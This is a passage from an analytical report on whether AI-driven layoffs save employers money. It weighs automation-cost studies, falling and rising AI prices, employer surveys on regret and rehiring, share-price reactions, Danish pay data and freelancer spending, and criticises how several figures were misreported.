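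Before the current generation of AI agents, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere studied which tasks were worth automating. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) examined 414 tasks that rely on vision, such as inspecting products for defects. They asked people who knew the jobs how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated the five-year cost of building, running and maintaining a computer vision system that accurate, and compared it with the wages. Only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks went to work that a firm would save money by automating.

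One example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000. They spend about 6% of their time checking whether ingredients have gone bad, so a perfect system would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. Developing a system costs about the same for five bakers as for five thousand. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. But if a single system did each task for the whole American economy, automation would save money on tasks that account for 88% of the wages paid for vision work.

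The 23% figure is now mainly of historical interest because it is based on each firm adapting its own vision system. A business today can rent a general model that millions of others also use, which is closer to the 88% case. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that any vendor could win more than a fraction of a market, partly because selling to so many different firms is expensive. General-purpose models have weakened that objection, though each customer still pays for its own integration.

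*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, is more useful for judging layoffs. In its model, firms can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. Good accuracy is fairly cheap in the model, but going from good to nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more, so the cheapest choice is often to automate the easier part and keep workers for the rest. The researchers found that, for single firms, automation would be worth its cost for work that accounts for about 11% of the wages paid for vision tasks, mostly through partial automation.

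The best choice depends on the task. Airport security screeners sort images into a few categories. If firms in an industry shared systems, AI could profitably take over about 24% of the screeners' working time, nearly all of it through full automation. Zoologists may have to tell more than 250 kinds of animal apart, and AI could profitably take over about 6% of their time but none of their tasks completely.

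An employer who cuts a whole job because AI can do most of it must either pay for the last, expensive improvements in the AI's accuracy, which raises AI fees in the formula, or find someone else to do the remaining work, which raises oversight or rehiring costs.

### Will cheaper AI turn losses into gains?

The median price of a million AI tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to less than $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used a better measure, the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. That cost fell by a factor of five to ten per year between April 2024 and November 2025. If it keeps falling at that rate, a company that loses money by replacing a worker with AI today could soon profit from it.

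The counterargument is that companies don't keep buying the same models or the same number of tokens. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the newest and best models rose three- to eighteenfold per year, because those models are larger and reason for longer. In March, Gartner (2026) forecast that the cost to AI providers of running a very large model would fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030, but estimated that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. At a tenth of the original price per token, an agent's task would cost between half and three times as much as a chatbot's did at the original price, and Gartner doesn't expect providers to pass on all their savings. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that the AI cost of each task handled by agents would rise more than fivefold through 2028.

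An employer deciding whether to replace a worker needs to compare AI with that worker, though, not with older AI. Gartner (2026) made such a comparison in January, forecasting that by 2030 AI would cost more than $3 for each customer service problem it resolves, more than many offshore human agents. But a worker who costs $80,000 a year would have to resolve more than 100 problems every working day to cost as little as $3 per problem.

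*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the costs of AI and human workers on a wider range of tasks. It disputes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that the hourly cost of the most capable AI is rising exponentially. The essay uses data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete half of the time. On tasks of that length, AI's cost as a share of the human cost has not risen from one leading model to the next. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete kept doubling about every three months. This is strong evidence that better AI doesn't have to cost more relative to the people it replaces, although test tasks are tidier than most jobs and the comparison leaves out the cost of oversight.

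The worked example shows how much each of these changes could matter. Suppose the $30,000 is $10,000 in AI fees and $20,000 in oversight, and the company refills 60% of the roles except where the table lists a different share.

| Change to the example | First-year net saving per role cut |
|---|---|
| No change | −$4,000 |
| AI fees fall by 90% | $5,000 |
| AI fees rise fivefold | −$44,000 |
| Oversight takes half the time | $6,000 |
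| The company refills 40% of roles instead of 60% | $9,000 |

Lower AI fees can save the company at most the $10,000 it was paying. Better models could save more, because the company would have less work to check and fewer roles to refill. A company might sensibly pay higher fees for such a model, since its overall losses would still shrink.

The falling-price argument looks stronger for routine work with a fixed volume, such as processing invoices. Once a model does that work well enough, the company doesn't need a better one and can keep buying the same performance as the price falls. Lichtenberg reported that firms that spoke to UBS already send routine tasks to cheaper models and save the best ones for their core business. The argument about heavier use fits programming and other open-ended work better, because there is always more of it to do. Bills for that work may well keep rising,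 but the company also gets more done, so a rising bill alone doesn't mean it is losing money.

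## What other surveys of employers found

Other surveys have asked employers about regret, rehiring or their returns from AI, but none of the main ones reports asking whether layoffs had cost more than they saved, so they can test parts of the 75% claim but not the figure itself. In the most useful one, by Gartner, companies with poor returns from automation had cut jobs about as often as companies with good returns. Surveys by Orgvue and the staffing firm Robert Half found that about a third of the companies that cut jobs because of AI had rehired, roughly half the rate Careerminds reported.

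### Regret and rehiring

Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) is the source of a widely quoted figure on regret. In February and March 2025, the research firm Vitreous World surveyed 1,163 senior business leaders for Orgvue at medium and large organisations in eight markets, including the United States, Britain and Singapore. Of these leaders, 39% had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55% of that 39% said they had made wrong decisions about those redundancies. The leaders who said so number about 250, or 21% of the whole sample.

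As with Careerminds' "nine in ten", respondents who admitted a mistake did not necessarily wish the layoffs undone, and their answers give no information about money. HR Dive, a trade news site, reported the result accurately. The headline of IT Brief UK's *Half of UK firms regret AI job cuts, turning to reskilling* (2025) was wrong in two ways, because the sample was international and the 55% was a share of only the firms that had cut jobs.

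In September 2025, Orgvue questioned 300 American HR managers for a smaller follow-up survey, *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026). Of the organisations that had made redundancies because AI promised to save money, 32% had needed to rehire staff. Orgvue doesn't give the size of this group. Economic conditions were the main reason for redundancies at 43% of organisations and restructuring at another 31%, so AI was the main reason at 26% at most, or 78 organisations. If the 32% refers only to those, its sampling error is at least 10 percentage points either way.

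Robert Half surveyed more than 2,000 American hiring managers, in a study that Fortune (2026) dates to April 2026. It reported that three in ten had eliminated positions after implementing AI and later added them back, but its web pages differ on which group this is a share of. *Navigating the AI era* counts only those who had eliminated positions, while *The AI hiring paradox* counts all employers, and Fortune repeated the latter version.

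The narrower base is almost certainly right. Dawn Fay, Robert Half's operational president, used it when she described the survey to the Pittsburgh television station WPXI (2026). Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* also used it in reporting Robert Half's survey of 1,365 Canadian hiring managers, where the share was 34%. The broader base is also hard to believe, because it would mean that at least 30% of American employers had cut jobs after adopting AI and then restored them. Yet only 23% of the hiring managers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs at their organisation over the next two years, while 54% expected an increase.

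The exact percentage varies too. The technology news site TechSpot, citing Fast Company, gave 29%. Fay gave 32%, as did IBISWorld's *The Doorman Fallacy*, citing CNBC. TechSpot and IBISWorld both give 44% for finance, so they are almost certainly describing the same survey. The gap probably comes from wording, since TechSpot's figure covers rehiring for exactly the same roles, while Fay's and IBISWorld's include similar ones, though it is a little odd that the finance figure is the same under both definitions. The gap can't come from the choice of base, because 29% of all employers would equal 32% of those who had cut jobs only if 91% of all employers had cut jobs after adopting AI. Both figures are about three in ten.

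The next table compares these results with those from Careerminds. Every row covers only employers that had cut jobs and linked the cuts to AI.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as rehiring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careerminds, February 2026 | American HR leaders | Refilled at least a quarter of the cut roles | 68.3% |
| Orgvue, September 2025 | American HR managers | Had to rehire staff | 32% |
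| Robert Half, April 2026 | American hiring managers | Added the positions back | About 30% |
| Canadian HR Reporter, on Robert Half's survey | Canadian hiring managers | Added the same or very similar roles back | 34% |

The Careerminds figure looks too high. It is about twice as high as the others, though it should be the lowest, because it leaves out companies that refilled fewer than a quarter of the roles, while the others seem to count any rehiring. A hiring manager may know only about one team, which would lower Robert Half's figures, but Orgvue questioned HR staff and still got 32%. Robert Half also had no commercial reason to understate rehiring, since it earns money when employers fill jobs.

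Only companies that refill roles can lose money on rehiring. If only a third of companies refilled any, even Careerminds' 30.9% would require nearly all of that third to have spent more on rehiring than the layoffs had saved. This is another sign that Careerminds' respondents were thinking of costs other than rehiring. Oversight may be one of those costs, as TechSpot reports that 38% of Robert Half's respondents had underestimated the need for human quality control.

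### Forrester's 55% and the forecasts

By late 2025 journalists were also crediting the 55% to Forrester, another research and advisory firm. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* reported that Forrester had noted that 55% of companies that cut staff in favour of automation regretted it. It later presented Orgvue's survey as separate research but gave the result only as "more than half", so readers couldn't see that the two numbers matched. TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* also credited Forrester. WorldatWork, an association for pay and benefits specialists, listed Orgvue's 55% and Forrester's 55% one after the other, as if one confirmed the other.

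Forrester most likely quoted Orgvue's 55% figure in a report for its clients, and journalists mistook it for Forrester's own. Orgvue had published the figure about six months earlier, about the same narrow group of employers, and Forrester's public summary of its *Predictions 2026* report doesn't contain it. This is an inference from one matching number, and such numbers sometimes match by chance. WorldatWork credits 32% to both Orgvue and Robert Half in the next item on its list, and those two did run separate surveys. But unless Forrester identifies a survey of its own, it is safer to count the two 55% figures as one finding.

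The claim also grew stronger as others repeated it. Orgvue reported that leaders had made wrong decisions about redundancies, ITPro said companies regretted the move, and WorldatWork said employers regretted it and "plan to reverse it". WorldatWork's version probably mixes the survey result with a forecast that Forrester did publish, which said half of AI-attributed layoffs would be quietly reversed. In January 2026 Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* restated the forecast as "over half".

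Gartner expects that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed customer service cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work, perhaps under other job titles, according to HRD's *When AI redundancies backfire*. In a Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, only 20% had reduced headcount because of AI. If that rate is typical and the forecast comes true, about 10% of customer service operations will have cut staff because of AI and then rehired.

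News reports often list these forecasts alongside survey results, but the forecasts are analysts' opinions about the future, not evidence of what employers have done. They also count different things: Forrester's counts layoffs, Gartner's customer service forecast counts companies, and Gartner's forecast that employers will rehire 30% by 2029 counts workers. A company that cuts 1,000 people and takes back ten would fully count towards the customer service forecast, even though it had rehired only 1% of the workers it cut.

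An employer can still save money after reversing a layoff. Forrester expects the jobs to return offshore or at lower wages, and if it is right, many of the reversals will cost workers more than employers. For example, a company that cuts a job costing $80,000 a year and later refills it abroad for $40,000 has reversed the layoff in Forrester's sense, but it saves $40,000 a year from then on.

### Gartner's comparison between companies

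Orgvue, Robert Half and Careerminds all asked employers that had cut jobs how the cuts had turned out. Gartner (2026) instead compared companies with good and poor returns to see which had cut jobs more often. In the third quarter of 2025, it surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. All the companies were piloting or using AI agents, intelligent automation or other technology that works with some independence.

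About 80% of the companies reported workforce reductions. The rate was "nearly equal" among companies with a higher *return on investment* (ROI, the gain relative to what they spent) and those with modest gains or negative outcomes. Gartner's release doesn't give the exact rates or the number of companies in each group.

This comparison provides much more information about layoffs than about regret among the companies that made them. Suppose 100 of the 350 companies had high returns and 250 did not. These group sizes are invented, but the 80% figure is Gartner's.

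| | Cut jobs | Did not cut jobs | Share that cut jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High returns | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Modest or negative returns | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Share with high returns | 29% | 29% | |

The layoffs don't explain the disappointing returns, because returns were modest or negative at 71% of the 280 companies that cut jobs and at 71% of those that kept their staff. A researcher who questioned only the companies that cut jobs would miss this comparison and might blame the layoffs. Whatever the real group sizes, if companies with high returns and those with lower returns cut jobs at the same rate, high returns must be equally common with and without cuts.

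The 55% regret figure in Orgvue's survey has the same weakness, because there is no similar figure for leaders who adopted AI without making redundancies. If half of those leaders also admitted to wrong decisions about staffing, regret would be only slightly more common among leaders who made redundancies.

Gartner found that companies with high returns from AI were neither more nor less likely to have cut jobs than companies with poor returns. This is evidence against the belief that job cuts are the main way to profit from AI, at least where executives counted the payroll savings as part of the return. It is also evidence against the belief that the cuts themselves made three in four companies worse off.

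A sample of 350 could miss a fairly large difference, though, because only about 70 of the companies had not cut jobs. With the invented group sizes, the sampling error on the difference between companies with and without cuts is about 12 percentage points, even if the sample was random. High returns could be ten points more or less common among companies that cut jobs, and the survey might still show no gap.

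#### Why it does not prove cause

Companies did not cut jobs at random. A company in trouble is more likely to lay people off and may also be worse at introducing new technology, which would make layoffs look more harmful than they are. A company whose AI works unusually well can do without more of its workers, which would make layoffs look more profitable than they are. The two effects could roughly cancel out and hide a real gain or loss from the cuts.

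The order of events is also unclear, because Gartner surveyed each company only once. Some companies may have cut jobs first and earned their returns later, while others may have cut jobs because the technology had produced disappointing results and they needed the money.

Gartner also does not say that AI caused the reductions. In January, Gartner (2026) said that only 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 resulted from AI making employees more productive. Among organisations with 10,000 or more employees, the pollster Gallup found that 33% of employees at those that had adopted AI reported workforce reductions, compared with 23% at those that had not. If AI adopters would otherwise have made reductions at the same rate as non-adopters, about 70% of their reductions would have happened anyway. The two groups surely differ in other ways, but a survey that counts every reduction must include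 many that had nothing to do with AI.

The size of the cuts may matter most. Gartner's figure counts a company that cut 1% of its staff the same as one that cut 30%. In *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026), Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst behind the study, described the cuts as "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts". A 1% cut could hardly change a company's returns. The survey is therefore good evidence that small cuts don't distinguish the companies that profit from AI, but much weaker evidence about replacing a whole department.

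Some of the coverage claimed more than Gartner had found. Angelo wrote that the companies with high ROI were not the ones reporting AI-related reductions, which can't be right if they cut jobs at nearly the same rate as the others, about 80%. ITPro's *Enterprises keep cutting staff for AI* reported that companies using autonomous tools had not seen the returns they expected, although one group in Gartner's survey had higher returns. Gartner encouraged such readings by writing in its own headline that AI layoffs "do not deliver returns".

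Gartner attributes the best returns to "people amplification", its name for augmentation combined with investment in skills and new roles. That may be right, but the evidence has the same gaps. Companies that already benefit from AI can more easily afford to train their staff, and Gartner sells advice on how to do it.

### Surveys on returns from AI in general

Many surveys cover whether AI is paying off at all. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger ones, for which the consultancy McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy.

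In that survey, 37% said AI had contributed to their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, a common measure of profit), about the same as a year earlier. Only 6% both attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and called its value significant. But 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. About one in five said operating costs, including tokens, had limited their organisation's use of AI.

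The other 63% in McKinsey's survey include organisations where AI made no visible difference to profit and respondents who didn't know. They did not all lose money, so the 37% isn't directly comparable with the 75% claim. A company with billions in revenue can save a few million with a useful AI system without anyone noticing it in the annual profit.

The larger problem is that most of these organisations had not replaced anyone, so their overall results can't confirm or refute a claim about the few that did. Among respondents whose organisations use AI, 14% said it had contributed to a decline in the total workforce over the past year. Suppose 100 such organisations include 14 that shrank partly because of AI and 37 that gained profit from it. The 37 could include all of the 14 or none of them, so the share of shrinking organisations that gained profit could be anything from 0% to 100% without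 changing the overall result.

McKinsey could narrow this down with the answers it already has, by comparing profit effects at organisations that shrank because of AI with those at the rest. It also asked how AI had changed costs within particular business functions. About four in ten respondents whose organisations use AI in supply chain management, service operations or manufacturing reported lower costs there. Respondents could also answer "cost increase", "no change" or "don't know", but the published chart leaves out those answers, so it doesn't show how many reported higher costs.

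The same survey does show that employers overestimated how many jobs AI would remove. In mid-2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, more than twice the 14% who reported a year later that it had. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* makes the same comparison. McKinsey found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered in both years, so a change in respondents is unlikely to explain the gap. The share expecting a reduction over the next year has since risen to 39%.

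Orgvue's annual surveys contain a similar missed forecast. In early 2025, 76% of leaders were confident their organisation would be taking full advantage of AI by the end of the year. Orgvue (2026) reported that this did not happen, and that 73% now expected it in the following year. Over the same period, the share without a clearly defined plan for deploying AI barely changed, from 27% to 28%.

The weakest of the three wordings in the August coverage is that replacing workers is "more costly than expected". Managers who expect too much from AI will often find this to be true.

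### Why the rates of AI-driven cuts differ so much

The share of employers reporting AI-related cuts ranges from 14% to nearly 80%, depending mostly on whom the researchers counted and what they counted as a cut. The last two rows give shares of layoffs and jobs rather than employers.

| Source and date | Base | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, third quarter of 2025 | 350 large companies piloting or using automation | Any workforce reduction, whatever the cause | About 80% |
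| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 HR professionals who had all made layoffs in the past year | Layoffs due to technology such as AI | 78.8% |
| Fortune, on a survey of finance chiefs, March 2026 | 750 American firms | Plans for some AI-related cuts | 44% |
| Orgvue, February–March 2025 | 1,163 leaders at medium and large organisations | Redundancies as a result of deploying AI | 39% |
| HRD, on Gartner's survey, October 2025 | 321 customer service leaders | Headcount reduced because of AI | 20% |
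| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | 1,521 respondents at organisations using AI | Total workforce down by at least 3% in a year because of AI | 14% |
| Gartner, January 2026 | Layoffs in the first half of 2025 | Layoffs resulting from AI making employees more productive | 1% |
| Fortune, March 2026 | About 125 million American jobs | Jobs that finance chiefs expect to lose to AI this year | 0.4% |

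Careerminds' 78.8% and McKinsey's 14% can both be accurate. Everyone in the Careerminds survey had made layoffs, whereas McKinsey's respondents included people at organisations that had laid off nobody. If 40 of every 100 organisations made layoffs in a given year and 78.8% of those 40 blamed technology, that would be about 32 of every 100 organisations. Most of the gap between the two figures would then come from the difference in who was surveyed.

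McKinsey also used a stricter criterion, counting an organisation only if AI had reduced its total workforce by at least 3%. A company with 10,000 employees that replaced 200 of them with AI would not count, because 200 is only 2%. Nor would a company of the same size that replaced 500 people but hired 400 others for work that AI had created. If 14 of the 32 organisations met this criterion, the two surveys would agree exactly. The 40 is an assumption, but plausible numbers can reconcile the surveys.

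Differences in wording and respondents could widen the gap further. Careerminds asked about technology in general, and it probably used an opt-in panel, which may have inflated the share. McKinsey let people say they didn't know, and 13% did.

Employers can also name AI as one reason among several. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, reported on a survey in which companies cited AI (44%), restructuring (42%) and tight budgets (39%) as the main reasons for their cuts. These percentages add up to 125%, so many companies must have given more than one reason. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced certain roles.

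Others who have looked at such cuts also doubt that AI is usually the main cause. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* describes weekly calls from clients whose chief executive wants to replace a fifth of the staff with AI. Nine times out of ten, the client has no mature AI system ready to do the work. Orgvue's *Fortune 500 companies struggling to deliver tangible benefits from AI* (2026) drew on the annual reports of large American companies and found that AI contributed to less than 10% of restructurings.

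The two rows from the finance chiefs come from the same survey and show how much the result depends on whether firms or jobs are counted. The researchers calculated that the planned cuts would total only about 502,000 jobs across the economy. If the firms planning them employ about 44% of American workers, they expect to cut less than 1% of their jobs.

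## What company accounts, share prices and job data show

Share prices, payroll records and company accounts don't depend on what a manager remembers or is willing to tell a pollster. They also show smaller effects than the surveys do. Investors barely react to the average AI-driven layoff, and a large Danish study found almost no change in pay or hours where people had adopted chatbots. The clearest savings so far come from companies that cut their spending on freelancers, whom the layoff surveys leave out.

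### Share prices and employee morale

Mark Ma, a professor of business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, published *Layoffs tied to AI hurt worker productivity* in August 2026, the same month as the 75% reports. He argued that AI-driven layoffs frighten the remaining employees and so destroy the gains AI was meant to bring. Fortune republished the article as *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*.

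Ma and his colleagues collected millions of employee reviews from Glassdoor, thousands of financial reports and about 10,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. They also gathered hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American listed companies over five years. Their AI Sentiment Tracker covers more than 3,200 firms, according to the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*.

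The average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero. Employees' comments about AI became much more negative after their company announced an AI-driven layoff. Companies whose employees viewed AI more favourably were more productive, but managers' optimism on earnings calls was not significantly related to productivity.

Ma gives no effect sizes, so readers cannot tell how much money is involved. He also does not explain how the team decided that AI had caused a layoff, or how it calculated productivity from the financial data.

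The 90% in Fortune's headline comes from a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, not from Ma's data. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the executives said AI had no effect on employment, and almost as many said it had none on productivity. At least three-quarters must therefore have seen neither effect. Most of these companies apparently hadn't made any AI-driven layoffs, so fear caused by such layoffs can't explain their lack of productivity gains.

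A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so the change after an announcement is a rough measure of what they think the news is worth. Researchers usually subtract the movement of the wider market. If a company's shares rise by 1.5% on a day when the market rises by 1%, researchers attribute 0.5 percentage points to the announcement.

Ma believes the average reaction was near zero because hidden costs cancel out the savings. That is possible, but investors may also have expected the cuts already. Or they may have learned from the layoffs that sales were worse than they had thought, which would offset the good news about costs. Reactions also varied a lot. Ma reports that they were negative or close to zero for more than half of the layoffs, so they could have been clearly positive for nearly half.

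Even so, the result is informative. If a company worth $10 billion announces cuts that will save it $20 million every year, investors who value a permanent saving at ten times its annual amount would add $200 million, or 2%, to the company's value. With 100 such announcements and daily price swings of around 3%, the sampling error of the average would be about 0.6 percentage points. A typical gain or loss of 2% would therefore be easy to see, and investors don't seem to expect either.

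The bank Goldman Sachs found a worse reaction, with shares falling by about 2% on average after layoffs that companies presented as automation or restructuring, according to Particle News' *Goldman Sachs finds AI layoff announcements now drive stock declines*. Shares fell more when companies spoke of restructuring, so the drop for those that spoke of automation was presumably less than 2%, closer to Ma's result. Companies making the cuts had weaker profit growth than others in their industry and faster-growing debt, so investors may have treated the layoffs as a sign of financial trouble.

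### How insecurity could reduce the gains from AI

According to Ma, employees who see colleagues lose their jobs to AI fear that they will be next and resist using it. They also have a good reason to hide any time it saves them, because admitting that eight hours of work now takes six gives managers an argument for a smaller team.

Fear can also harm work that has nothing to do with AI. Hans De Witte, an emeritus professor of work psychology at KU Leuven, told Fortune (2026) that some business leaders expect frightened employees to work harder, but that "massive empirical evidence" shows the opposite. Another researcher, Shoss, has found that people who fear for their jobs "want to play it safe", Fortune reported. They are unlikely to try new uses for AI, so the company pays the same AI bill for a smaller benefit.

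How much this matters depends on the size of the layoff. Workers in Denmark saved an average of 3% of their time with chatbots, according to Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Suppose a company could gain 3% from every employee in this way. It lays off a share *x* of its staff, AI does their work perfectly at no cost, and everyone else stops using AI out of fear. If each employee's work is worth what the employee costs, the company breaks even when

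*x* = 0.03 × (1 − *x*)

which gives *x* ≈ 2.9%. A company that cut 1% of its staff would lose more than it saved. One that cut 10% would still be well ahead, unless fear also made the remaining employees worse at their ordinary work. After losing the AI gains, the company would be ahead by 7.3% of its original staff costs, so those employees would have to become about 8% less productive to cancel the saving.

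Ma's mechanism therefore most plausibly explains losses from small cuts, which Gartner's analyst described as the usual kind. But a 1% cut is also the least likely to frighten a whole workforce into giving up AI.

### Other explanations for the same correlation

Ma reports that layoffs are associated with worse employee views of AI, and that worse views are associated with lower productivity. He doesn't report whether productivity fell after AI-driven layoffs, which would directly test his argument. Employees may dislike AI for several reasons, so the dislike that layoffs cause may not be the kind associated with low productivity.

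Poor management could produce both low productivity and complaints about AI. The AIDE Institute, which tracks how companies adopt AI, compared employee reviews with what the companies had done with AI. At companies whose leaders talked about AI more than they delivered, 27.5% of AI-related reviews were negative, according to Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026). The share was 12.6% where both talk and delivery were strong, and 7.2% where companies had concentrated on delivery. A researcher told HR Dive that employees "punish the gap" between what leaders say and what changes.

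Falling sales could also be the cause rather than the result. A company that sells less becomes less productive, lays people off and tells everyone that AI is the reason, and its employees then complain about AI.

Layoffs of any kind damage morale, too. Glassdoor's *Layoffs cast a long shadow* reports that current employees' ratings fell by 0.22 stars in the six months after layoffs at the best-rated companies, but by only 0.02 at poorly rated ones. The number of employees looking for other jobs rose by 40%, and the most valued staff were overrepresented among them. Some of the harm Ma attributes to AI may come from the layoffs themselves. He could check this by comparing AI-driven layoffs with other layoffs of the same size.

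Employees may also feel insecure when their company avoids layoffs. *Mixed Signals*, Cai's summary of research at Columbia Business School, reports that employers affected by generative AI reduced hiring, while affected employees worried more about their jobs and rated their chief executives lower.

### Pay, hours and jobs

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study is the most useful test of whether ordinary AI adoption has changed what employers pay for labour. They linked large surveys of chatbot use to government records of earnings and hours. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among similar people or workplaces that didn't adopt. If pay rose by 5% for adopters and 4% for non-adopters, the estimated effect would be one percentage point.

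Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives and that workers reported benefits. Yet earnings and hours had not measurably changed for individual workers or whole workplaces. The results rule out average effects larger than 2% after two years. The same was true of workplaces that had invested heavily.

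The reported time savings help to explain why. In a Danish working week of 37 hours, 3% is just over an hour. A team of 33 people would together save about as much time as one full-time employee works, but each person's spare hour comes at a different time, so the savings don't allow a manager to lay off any one of them.

A few workplaces could have made drastic cuts without changing the average much. If 3 in 100 workplaces of equal size halved their staff and the rest changed nothing, total hours would fall by 1.5%, which is too small a drop for the study to rule out. So the Danish results are strong evidence that large-scale replacement was rare, but they don't show whether it was profitable for the few employers that tried it. They also cover the early years of chatbots, before companies had the much more capable agents of late 2026.

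American payroll data show a larger effect on young workers. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of theory and evidence, reports that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% in relative terms. Particle News' *AI is reordering jobs* reports that older workers in those occupations kept their positions or gained. It also describes a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis, which found that employment in the most exposed sectors had fallen by about 1% since late 2022 while wages had risen faster than average, especially for experienced workers. Higher pay for senior staff offsets some of what an employer saves by hiring fewer juniors.

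*The Effect of AI on Marketing Employment* (Zhu, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used more than 110 million online employment records and found that marketing headcount fell more at companies with greater exposure to AI. This is not evidence that those companies' profits rose.

### Company accounts

Early adoption looks less encouraging in the accounts of listed companies. *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) studied 13,331 firms and identified adopters from what managers disclosed on earnings calls. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, adopters' revenue per employee fell by about 1.5 percentage points a year, while their headcount didn't change.

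These companies kept their staff, so the result doesn't show whether replacing workers pays. It also concerns an older generation of AI. The fall may have been temporary, because a company pays for new technology and reorganisation before it sees the benefits, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Some of the companies may also have talked about AI more than they used it. A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis concluded that AI's prominence on earnings calls reflected expected gains more than gains already made, according to CIO Dive.

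Other researchers have found gains. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026) cites Czarnitzki and colleagues, who found that German firms that used AI were more productive, and Babina and colleagues, who found that AI investment raised firms' growth, particularly at larger companies. The growth in the Babina study came mainly from new products, so a company can profit from AI without saving anything on payroll.

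Revenue per employee is also a poor guide to whether a layoff paid off, because it can rise even when profit falls. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees has $200 million in revenue, or $200,000 per employee. It lays off 100 people who each cost $80,000 and loses 5% of its revenue as a result. Revenue per employee rises to about $211,000, but the firm loses $10 million in sales and saves only $8 million in pay. Its profit falls unless the lower sales also reduce materials and other expenses by at least $2 million.

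### Savings on freelancers

The best evidence of savings comes from Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards and expense-management software. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracked what Ramp customers spent on AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and on online freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Ramp's *AI's first substitution*. For a company that spends $10 million a year, that would be a drop from $66,000 to $14,000 in spending on these marketplaces.

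Stevens found that the businesses that had relied most on freelancers spent only about three cents more on AI for each dollar less they spent on freelancers. If AI did all of the missing work, they saved about 97 cents on the dollar. But some of the work may have gone to employees or to freelancers hired elsewhere, and some may no longer have been necessary. The figures also leave out the cost of overseeing the AI. If an employee who costs $60 an hour spends eight hours directing and correcting the AI on a $500 job, that adds $480 and cancels nearly all of the saving.

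Freelancers are also unusually easy to replace. Ramp points out that they receive no severance and mostly do short, well-defined tasks that need little knowledge of the company. A company that replaces an employee has to pay severance and may have to rehire, so it shouldn't expect to save 97 cents on the dollar.

### How many layoffs AI causes

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month. The total is less than 0.2% of the roughly 125 million American jobs covered by the survey of finance chiefs. The finance chiefs expected AI to remove 502,000 jobs in 2026 alone.

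However, the share of announced layoffs attributed to AI is growing quickly. *A quarter of recent layoffs has been attributed to AI*, an Investing.com report, cites figures from Challenger, which compiles employers' announcements. Challenger linked 5% of announced layoffs to AI in 2025, 16% in 2026 up to the time of the report, and 26% in the latest month. The announcements alone can't show whether companies are replacing more people with AI or have become more willing to name it as the reason.

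#### AI as an excuse

Companies have several motives for blaming layoffs on AI. *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami* (University of Sydney, 2026) describes how some companies hired too many people during the pandemic and now find AI a "more palatable explanation" for the cuts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calls this "AI washing". Fortune reported that some chief executives also hope linking layoffs to AI will push the remaining employees to adopt it.

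Another motive is to please investors. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) cites reports that shares often rise when a company presents cuts as part of an AI strategy. Ma's near-zero average and Goldman's 2% fall suggest that such rises are less typical than executives may hope.

AI washing could make replacing workers with AI look either cheaper or more expensive than it is. A company that had hired 200 too many people could lay them off, blame AI and never need to refill the jobs. It would report an excellent result, although AI did none of their work. Another company might run short of money, cut staff it needs, blame AI and have to rehire within months. Its loss would count against AI even if it had never installed a working system. Surveys such as Careerminds' include both kinds of company in unknown proportions.

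#### Jobs that nobody fills

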